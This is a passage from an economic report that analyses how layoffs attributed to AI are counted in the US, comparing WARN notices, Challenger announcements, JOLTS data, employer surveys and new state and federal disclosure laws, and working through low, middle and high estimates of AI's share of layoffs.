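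This solves several of the problems with the P&G example. P&G's plan will appear in WARN data only when the company closes or shrinks a US site by enough to require a notice, which will give a date and a place. The federal notice has no question about AI, though New York has added one to its own form. WARN data can therefore show where large layoffs are coming, but usually not the reason for them.

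Listed companies also report major events to investors on a form called an 8-K. Crane, Green and colleagues (2024), at the Federal Reserve Board, built measures of layoffs from these filings and linked them to WARN notices from the same firms. The filings sometimes came before the WARN notices. The filings leave out private companies, and like press releases, they can describe plans that will take years to carry out.

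Goldman Sachs analysts look at earnings calls, on which executives of listed companies discuss their results with investors. A search of the transcripts can show how often executives connect AI with a smaller workforce, including plans to hire less, which companies rarely announce separately. But executives can mention AI and headcount together without giving a number of jobs, and they may repeat the same plan every quarter. The result is therefore better reported as a share of companies than as a count of layoffs, and it shouldn't be added to Challenger's figures. Goldman's estimate of AI's effect on monthly payroll growth is separate and doesn't depend on what executives say.

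### How well notices and announcements predict layoffs

The best evidence on WARN notices comes from *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (2022), by Krolikowski and Lunsford, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. They collected almost 75,000 notices from 33 states, covering more than 8 million workers. They removed revised notices to avoid counting the same workers twice, and compared the numbers with official data.

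Even if every notice had led to the layoffs it described, WARN notices would have accounted for only about 1.5% of private-sector layoffs and discharges from 2014 to 2018. They would have accounted for about 10% of workers who claimed unemployment benefits after mass layoffs and plant closings. *Warning Layoffs Ahead*, from Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, puts the share at 1% to 6% of JOLTS layoffs, with the highest share during the pandemic. Coverage is low even though firms with at least 100 workers account for 60% to 67% of US employment, because most layoffs are too small to need a notice, the one-third rule exempts many larger ones, and employers don't always comply. A 2003 federal audit found that the law applied to about a quarter of mass layoffs and closings, and that employers gave notice in only about a third of those cases.

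WARN notices cover only a small sample of layoffs, but they are a reasonable guide to large ones. They are a poor guide to layoffs at small businesses. To combine states whose records began at different times, Krolikowski and Lunsford estimated a common national trend, the WARN factor, and converted it into a number of workers. From the end of 2000 to 2019, that number had a correlation of 0.81 with JOLTS layoffs at establishments with 50 or more employees (1 would mean that they moved together perfectly). The correlation was only 0.38 for smaller establishments.

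WARN notices usually give one to two months' warning. Before the pandemic, almost two-thirds of notices came 40 to 80 days before the planned layoff. In the 2008 recession, WARN layoffs rose sharply in October, two months before JOLTS layoffs did. When the number of workers in a state's notices rose by 1,000, new claims for unemployment benefits rose by about 270 the next month, and job growth over two months was about 2,100 lower. The effect on claims is small compared with the average state's total of about 10,000 a month. Adding WARN data also improved forecasts of the national unemployment rate more than two months ahead.

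Notices may not give advance warning when employers are themselves surprised. In March 2020, the typical notice arrived at about the same time as the layoff. Employers also don't have to go through with the cuts. Counts for individual states can spike, as Challenger's does. On one day in January 2003, United Airlines filed two notices covering almost 20,000 workers around Chicago.

The evidence that Challenger's announcements predict layoffs is less convincing. Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026), a post on an economics blog, compared them with quarterly JOLTS layoffs, adjusting for seasonal patterns and excluding the pandemic. It used a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another. The result was significant at the 1% level, so announcements seem to contain some information about later layoffs. Despite its name, the test doesn't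 show that announcements cause layoffs, or that they predict them accurately.

The author concluded in February that layoffs should rise going into 2026. By October they had fallen instead.

Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) had already written in November that Challenger's announcements had become less closely related to actual layoffs, and that WARN filings were the better leading indicator. WARN filings had also risen in October 2025, but by less than the announcements. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Challenging The Challenger Report* noted that October's jump in announcements had not shown up in unemployment claims.

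Layoffs probably did rise in autumn 2025, so the sceptics were only partly right about that October, but the increase didn't last. JOLTS figures now put layoffs and discharges that month at about 1.89 million, or roughly 1.2% of employment. FXStreet's *Waiting for the other shoe to drop* (2025) had reported 1.0% to 1.1% for the eight months before July, a period when the WARN factor was already elevated. Challenger's total of announced layoffs then fell 71%, from 153,074 in October 2025 to 43,994 in October 2026. JOLTS layoffs fell only about 17% over the same year, so Challenger's total showed the right direction but exaggerated the size of the change.

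These tests all use layoffs or announcements for all reasons combined, so none of them shows that AI-attributed cuts predict anything. That would be hard to test yet, because the AI series has only 43 months of data and a handful of companies account for much of its movement.

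## Checking the reasons employers give

Employers can blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice called AI washing, and they can also leave AI out when it was a real cause. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2026 that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do" and that there was also "some real displacement by AI", according to JBizNews' *Artificial Intelligence Named Top Driver of U.S. Job Cuts* (2026). He did not say how common each was. OpenAI sells AI, so it has an interest in its products looking useful and in the public not blaming them for unemployment.

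### Why employers might blame AI

Layoffs often suggest that sales are falling or that managers hired too many people. Saying that AI can now do the work gives investors a more flattering explanation. Investors sometimes reward companies for associating themselves with AI. Shares in Allbirds, a shoe company, rose roughly 600% after it announced a move from footwear to AI, JBizNews reported. But Allbirds was changing its whole business, so the case is weak evidence that investors reward AI layoffs. A better test would compare share prices after layoffs blamed on AI with those after similar layoffs blamed on other causes.

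Some evidence suggests that companies that talk about AI also behave differently. Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker studied what executives at nearly all S&P 500 companies told investors about the third quarter of 2025. *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that AI's share of the layoffs they discussed had grown to just above 15%. Companies that had discussed AI in relation to their workforce had also cut job openings more sharply that year.

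Companies that talked about AI therefore did cut recruiting, but AI may not have been the cause. Walker found that the companies that talked most about tariffs had also cut their job openings disproportionately. Some companies planned to deal with higher costs by hiring less, reducing headcount or investing in AI. If one of them later cut jobs, it could truthfully blame either tariffs or AI, and would probably choose whichever sounded better.

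Readers can exaggerate AI's role in job cuts even when a company's statements are accurate, as Oracle's annual report for investors shows. The company disclosed in June 2026 that its worldwide workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 over its fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). It stated separately that adopting AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, so this is better evidence than a press release. But the statement doesn't specify how many of the 21,000 jobs AI eliminated. The 21,000 is also a net change in headcount, not the number of people laid off.

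### Why employers might keep quiet

Blaming AI for layoffs also has drawbacks for employers. Employees who expect software to replace them have little reason to help make it work, and customers may worry that service will get worse. Unions can use the admission in a dispute.

Proposed laws give employers another reason not to cite AI when they explain layoffs. New York state senator Michelle Hinchey first proposed a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI, but dropped it because she had no clear answer on where the money would go, National Law Review reported. Another New York proposal, the Automation Displacement Protection Act, would give affected employees a 90-day transition with continued pay or retraining. Employers that broke the rules could lose state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years and face fines of up to $10,000 a day for willful violations, according to National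 Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Neither proposal has become law, but a cautious company might still avoid mentioning AI in documents that regulators could later use against it.

It is harder to measure how often employers hide AI's role in layoffs than to measure AI washing, because employers that hide their reasons leave no public statement to check. One alternative is to ask laid-off workers. In a Gallup poll published in June 2026, only 1% of them identified AI as the primary reason they lost their jobs. Gallup noted that this may understate AI's indirect effect, since AI can make a broader restructuring possible without the employer calling it AI-driven. Workers also rely partly on what their employers tell them, so their answers aren't a fully independent check.

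By July 1, 2026, the layoff tracker SkillSyncer had recorded 267 layoff events covering more than 185,000 jobs. In public announcements, employers explicitly cited AI or automation as a contributing cause of 56% of the events. The gap between that figure and Gallup's 1% doesn't measure AI washing, because Gallup reports a share of workers and covers only the primary reason, while SkillSyncer reports a share of events, each of which may have had several causes. Layoffs at well-known companies are also more likely to get into a tracker.

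### Testing one company's explanation

The most direct test is whether AI was doing the work before the layoffs. Outsiders rarely have access to the company records that would show this, but they can check a few things:

- **Does the employer name the work?** Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) suggests that an AI plan that can't name the work it redesigns looks much like ordinary cost cutting.
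- **Was the system already in use?** A purchase or a pilot project shows an intention. Figures for completed work, such as customer questions resolved, are much stronger evidence.
- **Did the cuts fall on that work?** If the AI writes software and the layoffs are mostly in warehouses, the explanation needs more support.
- **What else changed?** Falling sales, a merger or new tariffs might have led to the same cuts.
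- **What happened afterward?** Hiring people for the same jobs a few months later suggests that the employer overestimated the AI or had another reason for the layoffs.

Salesforce does fairly well on the first two tests because it published the share of customer questions that its software resolves. Oracle's statement does worse because it doesn't connect a number of lost jobs to particular work. A company that fails these tests may still be telling the truth, but its announcement gives outsiders little reason to count the whole cut as AI-driven.

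### What employers report in surveys

Employers have less reason to impress investors or avoid bad publicity in a survey that doesn't publish individual replies. Every August since 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey whether they used AI in their business processes in the past six months and whether they changed their workforces as a result. Firms that use AI only to search for information don't count as users.

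In August 2026, 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers reported using AI, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog. The firms that used AI reported these changes:

| Change because of AI | Service firms using AI | Manufacturers using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 4% | none |
| Hired fewer workers than they otherwise would have | about 15% | a handful |
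| Hired more workers | about 13% | none |
| Retrained workers | just over a third | more than 20% |

These percentages cover only firms that use AI, so the shares of all firms are lower. Since 61% of service firms use AI, about 2.4% of all service firms laid off workers because of AI, 9% hired less because of it and 8% hired more.

AI layoffs were rarer a year earlier, when 40% of service firms used AI and 1% of those firms reported AI layoffs. That is about 0.4% of all service firms, so the share grew roughly sixfold in a year. A few firms could account for that growth. If 200 service firms had answered each time, for example, the number with AI layoffs would have risen from about one to five.

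These figures, like S&P Global's, count firms rather than workers, so the similar shares of firms hiring more and hiring less don't show that AI's net effect on hiring was close to zero. The firms that cut back may be much larger or much smaller than those that expanded.

Reduced hiring is also harder to report accurately than layoffs, because a manager has to estimate how many people the firm would have hired without AI. A manager who planned to recruit ten analysts and cancelled four of the posts after buying new software can make a reasonable estimate, but if the firm also lost a major client that year, the manager is mostly guessing.

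Employers may also expect more AI layoffs than they carry out. In August 2025, 13% of service firms expected to lay off workers because of AI over the next six months, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025). The 4% reported a year later is much lower, but it doesn't directly test that forecast because the later survey covered only layoffs since about February 2026, when the six-month forecast period ended. Both surveys could therefore have missed layoffs made during those six months.

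Campus Technology also mentions a Dallas Fed survey in which 10% of business executives said AI had decreased their need for workers. That figure is not a layoff rate, because a company that needs fewer workers can stop replacing those who leave or use the spare time to take on more work instead of laying people off.

The Census Bureau included special questions about AI in its nationwide Business Trends and Outlook Survey in the winter of 2023–24. About 27% of businesses using AI reported that it had replaced tasks done by workers, but only about 5% reported any change in employment because of it. Those answers are too old to describe the AI of late 2026. They still help explain why claims about what AI can do differ from claims about jobs, since a business can automate part of many people's work without eliminating anyone's position.

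AI layoffs seem much less common in the New York survey than in public announcements. AI washing may explain some of the difference, but so may which companies were surveyed. Three-quarters of service firms described their AI investments as minimal to modest, and at the median service firm using AI, only 17% of workers used it. Many of the best-known AI layoffs come from large technology companies that have invested far more. A confidential survey of those same companies, matched with their public statements, would be a better test of whether they tell investors something different from what they say in confidence.

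### The old federal survey of mass layoffs

Until 2013, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracked large layoffs and the reasons employers gave for them through a program called Mass Layoff Statistics. The program recorded a mass layoff when at least 50 people from one establishment filed new unemployment insurance claims within five weeks. If the layoff lasted more than 30 days, state officials contacted the employer and asked for the main economic reason.

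Employers very rarely chose automation from the list of reasons, but that doesn't prove it rarely eliminated jobs. A factory might install a machine in a good year and keep its staff, then lay people off when orders fall. The manager would probably name the fall in orders, even if the machine was why the company never needed to hire those workers back. Asking for one main reason also hides any secondary causes.

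The program had two advantages over today's layoff trackers. An employer couldn't avoid being counted by staying quiet, because workers' unemployment claims revealed the layoff. The bureau also kept individual answers confidential, so an employer gained little by blaming earlier forms of automation or hiding their role. But the program missed layoffs at small employers, gradual reductions and jobs that companies never filled. It ended in across-the-board federal budget cuts, years before employers began citing generative AI.

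### New York's checkbox

New York has tried to collect similar information through its WARN notices. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a checkbox for employers to mark if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and those who check it must name the technology. By May 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI or automation, according to National Law Review. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, repeated in December that no notice had cited AI.

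A result of zero doesn't mean that AI caused no layoffs in New York, even if every employer answered truthfully. Suppose AI contributed to layoffs at 1% of the companies that have to file. The chance that none of 160 companies would report it is

0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.20

or about one in five. At 5% of companies, the chance falls to about 1 in 3,700. If the filers were a random sample of similar employers and all answered truthfully, the true share would probably be below 2%.

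That upper limit is hard to reconcile with SkillSyncer's finding that 56% of layoff events publicly cited AI or automation. SkillSyncer's tracker covers different companies, many of them in industries that use a lot of AI. But even if New York's share were only a tenth as large, a few employers would very likely have checked the box. Some employers who would mention AI to investors probably leave the box blank.

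The form's design makes it easy for employers to leave the box blank. State officials added the question to the filing system without changing the statute, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. The form is also unclear about what counts as "technological innovation or automation" and whether AI has to be the only reason. An employer that leaves the box blank is unlikely to face any consequences, while one that checks it may attract attention from reporters and union officials. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella quotes, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would write an AI disclosure into the WARN law itself.

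The form also misses small layoffs. New York's rules are broader than the federal ones, covering companies with 50 or more employees and some layoffs of as few as 25 people, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). But an employer that dismisses ten people, or stops replacing those who leave, may not have to file.

### Newer state laws

Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has required employers who file a federal WARN notice with the state to disclose whether the layoffs are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence" or other technology, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. "Related to" is a loose test. A company that cut payroll to pay for AI could reasonably answer yes or no if the software does none of the laid-off workers' jobs.

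California's new law, SB 951, requires much more detail. It applies when AI or other automated technology causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), which reproduces the text, the employer must then state:

- the number, occupations and work location of the people whose layoffs are substantially due to the technology
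- the job functions that the technology will automate
- the type of AI system or other technology responsible

The state will publish summaries of the notices and a statewide total each quarter. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 30, 2026, and Giella gives July 2027 as its start date, so the law will provide no evidence about layoffs in 2026.

The details make false answers easier to catch. If an employer claims that software will take over invoice processing, the people who processed the invoices will know whether that is plausible. They can also object if the notice leaves out software they spent six months training. They would have much less to dispute if the employer had only ticked a checkbox. But "substantial part" is still a matter of judgment, and an employer who decides that AI played only a minor role can avoid the extra questions.

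Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that SB 951 leaves the size thresholds and penalties unchanged. The state's WARN law applies at sites that have employed at least 75 people in the past year, and it defines a mass layoff as one affecting at least 50 employees within 30 days. The fine for failing to give required notice is at most $500 a day. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

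An early version of the law would have captured much more. It would have required employers to give 90 days' notice when technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, and to notify the state when they reduced or stopped hiring because of AI. Lawmakers narrowed the hiring rule to cases where hiring stopped completely, and later removed it. The final law instead requires a state report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028.

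The removal matters because a company can shrink a department for years without a mass layoff. Even the final law's definition, which the state will use for its report, covers only the permanent end of hiring for an occupation or position. A company that cut its hiring of junior programmers from 100 a year to ten would not meet it.

### New York's annual reporting bill

The AI Labor Information Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2026, comes much closer to covering these gradual losses. It would apply to businesses operating in the state with more than 50 employees, and to publicly traded companies of any size. Each year they would estimate how many employees they displaced or hired because of AI, how many had their hours changed, and how many positions they left unfilled. The state would publish totals by sector, region and business size, according to the New York State Senate's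 *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by early September, when lawmakers were still urging her to act, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it. If she signs, the first reports would be due on March 1, 2027.

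Employers would report losses due "in whole or in part" to their use of AI. That wording makes a company less likely to blame another cause for losses due to AI, but it can make the total too high. In the earlier example of a company with falling sales, AI added 30 job losses to those that would have happened anyway, while either AI or falling sales alone would have caused 20 others. The company might report 30 or 50, and the state could not tell whether it had counted those 20.

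David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told National Law Review that employers often can't identify how much AI contributed to a layoff. Replacing customer support agents with chatbots is a clear case, but most AI tools make workers more productive without directly replacing them. If AI saves 40 accountants an hour each in an eight-hour day, the total equals the working time of five full-time accountants, but no particular job has disappeared. If the firm lays off five accountants the next time business slows, it has no simple way to decide how many of those layoffs to attribute to AI.

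Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law warned that the information is likely to be "inaccurate, unhelpful, or both" without a standard way to measure AI's effects. He suggested the state work with AI companies to get more timely information about AI use. These companies' records could show which tasks businesses give to AI, and employers would have less influence over the results. But usage records don't show who lost a job, and AI companies have their own interest in how the results look.

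The bill's penalties mainly encourage employers to file a report. Failing to file could cost up to $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, which a large company could easily afford. A conveniently low estimate is harder to punish, because the company can argue that it would have cut the same jobs without AI.

### The federal bill

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would create a national version. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in November 2025. Federal agencies, public companies and certain private companies would have to send quarterly reports to the Department of Labor, according to TechRadar's *New US Senate bill calls for agencies and companies to be forced*. The reports would cover layoffs and unfilled positions due to AI, along with hiring and retraining, the news site MeriTalk reported. The department would publish the results.

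Including hiring would let readers compare gross and net effects, and quarterly reports would arrive sooner than New York's annual ones. But companies would still decide which layoffs were "substantially due" to AI, and they might give the government the same convenient explanation they give investors. Small private firms would probably still not be counted.

Congress has not passed the bill. The Senate version went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and House members introduced theirs on June 18, 2026. Unless they become law first, both will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sponsors can then introduce them again. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six federal bills on assessing or addressing AI's effects on work between March 2025 and March 2026.

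### Comparing the forms

The forms differ most in which events make an employer answer:

| Program or law | What triggers a report | What the employer reports about technology | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Layoff Statistics | At least 50 benefit claims in five weeks | Main reason for a lasting layoff | Ended in 2013 |
| New York WARN form | A layoff large enough for a state notice | Whether technology contributed, and its name | In use |
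| Connecticut WARN rule | A layoff large enough for a federal notice | Whether AI or other technology was related | In use |
| California SB 951 | A mass layoff, relocation or closure | Jobs lost, tasks automated and technology used | Starts in July 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | An annual deadline | Job losses, hires, hours and unfilled posts | Passed by the legislature |
| Federal Clarity Act | A quarterly deadline | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining | Not passed |

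Suppose an insurer with 600 employees in New York buys AI software that answers customers' questions. It lays off 20 people and does not replace 30 others who quit. It also ends its contract with an outside call center, which then lays off 60 of its 150 employees. AI has led to the loss of 110 jobs in total.

The insurer's 20 layoffs are too few to require a WARN notice. The call center has to file one, but it may know only that it lost a client. New York employers already give contract termination as a reason for layoffs. If the call center does the same, the checkbox will record none of the 110 losses, even with truthful reporting.

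Under the AI Labor Information Act, the insurer would report its 20 layoffs and 30 unfilled posts. The call center would report none, because the bill covers only losses from an employer's own use of AI and the insurer owns the software. The state total would be 50, which leaves out the call center's losses. It would also leave out job losses at a company like Chegg, which can lose customers to other businesses' AI products.

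A more useful form would ask employers for facts they know before asking them to judge the cause. Employers know when a system began answering calls, how many it resolves and whether they plan to refill a post, but not how many people they would have employed without AI. California's questions about job functions and technology are a good start, and the same questions would be useful for posts that companies leave empty.

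The government could also add questions to surveys it already runs. Congressional staff have urged Labor Department and Census Bureau officials to do this, according to Hoodline (2026). A question attached to JOLTS, for example, could reach small employers and link AI-related layoffs to a known national total. Individual answers would stay confidential, so employers would have much less reason to tailor them to impress investors. But even a truthful manager would have to guess how much of a layoff was due to AI, and the sample might contain too few such layoffs to give a reliable monthly number.

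## Calculating AI's share of layoffs and turnover

The usual way to estimate AI's share of layoffs is to divide Challenger's count of AI-attributed cuts by an official total. The arithmetic is simple, but a careless choice of period or total can change the answer by a factor of ten or more. A sound calculation has five steps:

1. Fix the period and use it for both numbers.
2. Take the count of AI cuts for that period, and state what it counts.
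3. Choose the official total that fits the question.
4. Check whether timing or seasonal adjustment could distort the result.
5. Report a range, because employers' stated reasons may be wrong and most layoffs come with no public reason at all.

### January to October 2026

JOLTS data for 2026 currently run through October, so a comparison can cover at most ten months. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI through November, including 20,992 in November, according to Human Resources Director. That leaves 121,401 for January through October.

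The table shows the official totals for the same months. The last column divides Challenger's monthly AI count by that month's layoffs and discharges.

| 2026 | Layoffs and discharges | All separations | AI-attributed cuts as a share of layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,660,000 | 5.1 million | 0.46% |
| February | 1,721,000 | 5.0 million | 0.27% |
| March | 1,884,000 | 5.4 million | 0.81% |
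| April | 1,667,000 | 5.0 million | 1.29% |
| May | 1,761,000 | 5.3 million | 2.19% |
| June | 1,785,000 | 5.3 million | 0.79% |
| July | 1,702,000 | 5.1 million | 0.64% |
| August | 1,768,000 | 5.2 million | 0.20% |
| September | 1,641,000 | 5.3 million | 0.24% |
| October | 1,570,000 | 5.2 million | 0.08% |
| Ten months | 17.2 million | 51.9 million | 0.71% |

All of these official figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, some through sites that republish them. The layoff figures for January and February are from YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), those for April and May are from FRED's *Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), and those for June to September are from the bureau's *Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* (2026). The separation figures for January and February are from YCharts' *US Total Separations* (2026), March is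 from CryptoCraft's *US Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), October is from Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026), and the rest are from the bureau's monthly releases.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of April layoffs was about 1,692,000. Its *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026) put the drop from March to April at 192,000, which gives a calculated March figure of about 1,884,000.

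The Bureau of Labor Statistics will revise some of these numbers, but revisions barely affect AI's ten-month share of layoffs. In its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026), the bureau raised its estimate of August layoffs by 127,000, which is more than all the AI-attributed cuts in ten months. Another upward revision of that size would lower AI's share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

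### Choosing the denominator

The same 121,401 cuts can produce very different percentages:

| Denominator | Size, January to October | AI-attributed cuts as a share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced job cuts | 617,189 | 20% | When employers announce cuts, how often do they blame AI? |
| Layoffs and discharges | 17.2 million | 0.7% | How large are these cuts next to all layoffs and firings? |
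| Gross job losses | about 25 million | about 0.5% | How large are they next to all the shrinkage at individual workplaces? |
| All separations | 51.9 million | 0.2% | How large are they next to total turnover? |
| Payroll employment | about 160 million | 0.08% | How large are they next to the number of jobs? |

Layoffs and discharges are the best denominator for most questions about displacement because they count people whose employers ended their jobs. By this measure, there is about one AI-attributed cut for every 141 layoffs and discharges.

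Total separations are useful for measuring how much of the movement out of jobs AI accounts for, but they make any kind of layoff look small. In 2025, quits made up 60.6% of separations and layoffs 33.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Dividing AI-driven layoffs by total separations instead of total layoffs therefore cuts AI's share by about two-thirds. An analyst who wants to play down AI could choose separations for that reason alone.

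The figure for gross job losses is the roughest. Business Employment Dynamics comes out too late to cover the whole period, so the 25 million is based on an assumed loss of 7.5 million jobs a quarter, close to the usual level in recent years. The series also covers only private employers. Because it counts net declines in employment at each workplace rather than layoffs, the 0.5% only shows how AI layoffs compare in size with gross job losses.

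Dividing the cuts by payroll employment comes closer to measuring a worker's risk. The 121,401 cuts over ten months equal about one in every 1,300 payroll jobs. The risk is much higher in some occupations, which a national average doesn't show.

### Why 20% and 0.7% are both correct

Employers announced 617,189 job cuts from January to October, according to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026). That equals only 3.6% of the layoffs and discharges in the same months. The two AI percentages differ by exactly this factor:

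AI cuts ÷ all layoffs = (AI cuts ÷ announced cuts) × (announced cuts ÷ all layoffs)

0.7% = 19.7% × 3.6%

The 3.6% is a ratio of two different counts. Challenger's total includes planned cuts, some jobs abroad and some reductions through attrition, so fewer than 3.6% of US layoffs may appear in it. The rest happen without an announcement that Challenger records, as when a restaurant lets two cooks go.

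A low share of national layoffs therefore does not show that AI is unimportant compared with other causes. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers blamed market and economic conditions for 130,531 cuts over the same ten months, more than for any other reason. Those cuts equal only 0.8% of national layoffs, although the state of the economy clearly explains more than 1% of them. Any reason looks tiny by this method because the numerator counts only announced cuts, while the denominator counts all layoffs.

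The 20% has the opposite weakness. It describes the employers who announce cuts, and they aren't typical of employers who lay people off.

### How the period changes the answer

Using only October's data would put AI-attributed cuts at 0.08% of layoffs, while using only May's would put them at 2.19%, about 27 times as high. Almost all of that difference comes from the number of AI-attributed cuts, which depended on whether a few large companies happened to make announcements. Monthly layoffs stayed between 1.57 million and 1.88 million all year.

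The timing also differs, because Challenger counts a cut when the employer announces it and JOLTS counts it when the worker leaves. Shifting the announcements by a month to allow for this lag makes almost no difference over ten months. AI-attributed cuts from December 2025 to September 2026 came to 120,278, or 0.70% of layoffs from January to October 2026. For a single month, the shift can matter a great deal. Dividing September's AI-attributed cuts by October's layoffs gives 0.25%, three times the share when October's cuts are used instead.

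A one-month shift doesn't correct for plans that last for years. It is best to spread those cuts over the life of the plan, or to exclude them until people start to leave. Procter & Gamble's November plan falls just outside the ten months, but anyone who updates the calculation will have to decide how to treat it.

The JOLTS figures here are seasonally adjusted and Challenger's are not, so dividing a Challenger count by a JOLTS count can make an ordinary month look unusual. The adjustment can be very large. Employers made 3.9 million hires in December 2025, but the adjusted figure was 5.3 million because hiring is always slow at that time of year. Over a full calendar year, the adjustments mostly cancel out and the problem nearly disappears.

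In 2025, the latest full year, JOLTS recorded 21.2 million layoffs and discharges and 62.8 million separations. Employers attributed 54,836 cuts to AI that year, or 0.26% of layoffs and 0.09% of separations. AI's share of layoffs in the first ten months of 2026 was thus 2.7 times its 2025 level. But Challenger put another 20,219 cuts in 2025 under "technological update", some of which may have involved AI. If all of them did, AI's share of layoffs in 2025 was 0.35%, and the 2026 share was double that.

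### A low estimate

All the percentages so far compare what employers announced with what happened to workers. Estimating how many US layoffs AI caused requires subtracting announced cuts that were abroad, never led to layoffs or had another cause, and adding AI layoffs that nobody announced.

A low estimate makes the first correction severely and skips the second. Challenger's totals don't show how many AI-attributed cuts were abroad or how many employers dropped, so the percentages have to be assumptions. Suppose that half the cuts were at US workplaces, since large technology companies often announce worldwide totals. Suppose that 70% of those had led to layoffs by October, with the rest still to come, abandoned or achieved through attrition. Finally, suppose that only a quarter of those layoffs would not have happened without AI:

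121,401 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.25 ≈ 10,600

That is 0.06% of national layoffs. This figure is probably too low, because it leaves out any layoffs AI caused at employers who didn't mention AI.

### A high estimate

The opposite extreme is to assume that AI's share of unannounced layoffs is the same as its share of announced ones. AI layoffs would then be 19.7% of 17.2 million, or about 3.4 million in ten months.

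The monthly figures are enough to reject the assumption that AI's share of announced cuts also holds for national layoffs. In Challenger's data, that share was 40% in May and 3% in October. Applied to national layoffs, those shares imply about 700,000 AI layoffs in May and 45,000 in October. Total layoffs fell by only 191,000 between the two months, so layoffs for all other reasons would have had to rise from about 1.06 million to 1.52 million while AI layoffs fell. It is much more likely that a few large announcements moved Challenger's share and that layoffs at most employers didn't follow the same pattern.

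The industries don't match either. Technology companies made 28% of the cuts announced through October. In the official data for September, the information sector and finance and insurance together accounted for 85,000 layoffs, about 5% of the total. Construction, retail, and leisure and hospitality accounted for 533,000, or nearly a third. (The two industry classifications differ, and some technology companies fall outside the information sector, but not by enough to close that gap.)

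| Industry, September 2026 | Layoffs and discharges | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and business services | 419,000 | 26% |
| Leisure and hospitality | 244,000 | 15% |
| Health care and social assistance | 154,000 | 9% |
| Retail trade | 151,000 | 9% |
| Construction | 138,000 | 8% |
| Information | 46,000 | 3% |
| Finance and insurance | 39,000 | 2% |
| All other industries | 450,000 | 27% |

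Professional and business services, the largest group, includes law firms and software consultants but also temporary staffing agencies, cleaners and security guards, so its size does not necessarily support the high estimate. Across all industries, the JOLTS total includes firings for cause and the end of temporary and seasonal jobs. AI had little to do with most of these cases, and employers rarely announce them.

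In January 2026, workplaces with fewer than 50 employees accounted for 669,000 of the 1,558,000 private-sector layoffs, or 43%. Those with at least 5,000 employees accounted for 16,000, or 1%, so little of the national total came from the big corporate campuses that dominate news about AI. These figures don't measure layoffs by company size, because a large company can have many small workplaces.

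The high estimate is harder to dismiss if it covers only some industries. Information, finance and insurance, and half of professional and business services averaged about 311,000 layoffs a month from June to September, or about 3.1 million over ten months at that rate. If AI caused 20% of those layoffs and none elsewhere, the total would be about 610,000, just under 4% of national layoffs. National totals alone can't rule that out. But AI would have to cause as large a share of layoffs at a ten-person accounting firm as employers attribute to it at the companies Challenger tracks.

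### A middle estimate

A middle estimate can apply smaller discounts to the same announced cuts. If 70% of the cuts were at US workplaces, 80% of those had led to layoffs by October, and half of those layoffs would not have happened without AI, the result is about 34,000 layoffs.

Unannounced layoffs need separate assumptions. The 3.1 million layoffs in office-based industries are a reasonable starting point, and three further steps reduce them:

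- Half were at workplaces that use AI. Nationally, 25% of workplaces do, according to Census Bureau data that Lichtenberg cites, but the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. This leaves about 1.55 million layoffs.
- Half of those were decisions to shrink or reorganize. The rest were firings for cause or the end of temporary jobs. This leaves about 780,000.
- AI caused 10% of those, half the share that employers claim in announcements. This leaves about 78,000.

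Together, the announced and unannounced layoffs come to about 112,000, or 0.65% of the national total. Some announced cuts are also among the 3.1 million, but the overlap is too small to matter at this level of precision.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI layoffs that employers announced | 10,600 | 34,000 | 121,000 |
| AI layoffs that nobody announced | none | 78,000 | 3.3 million |
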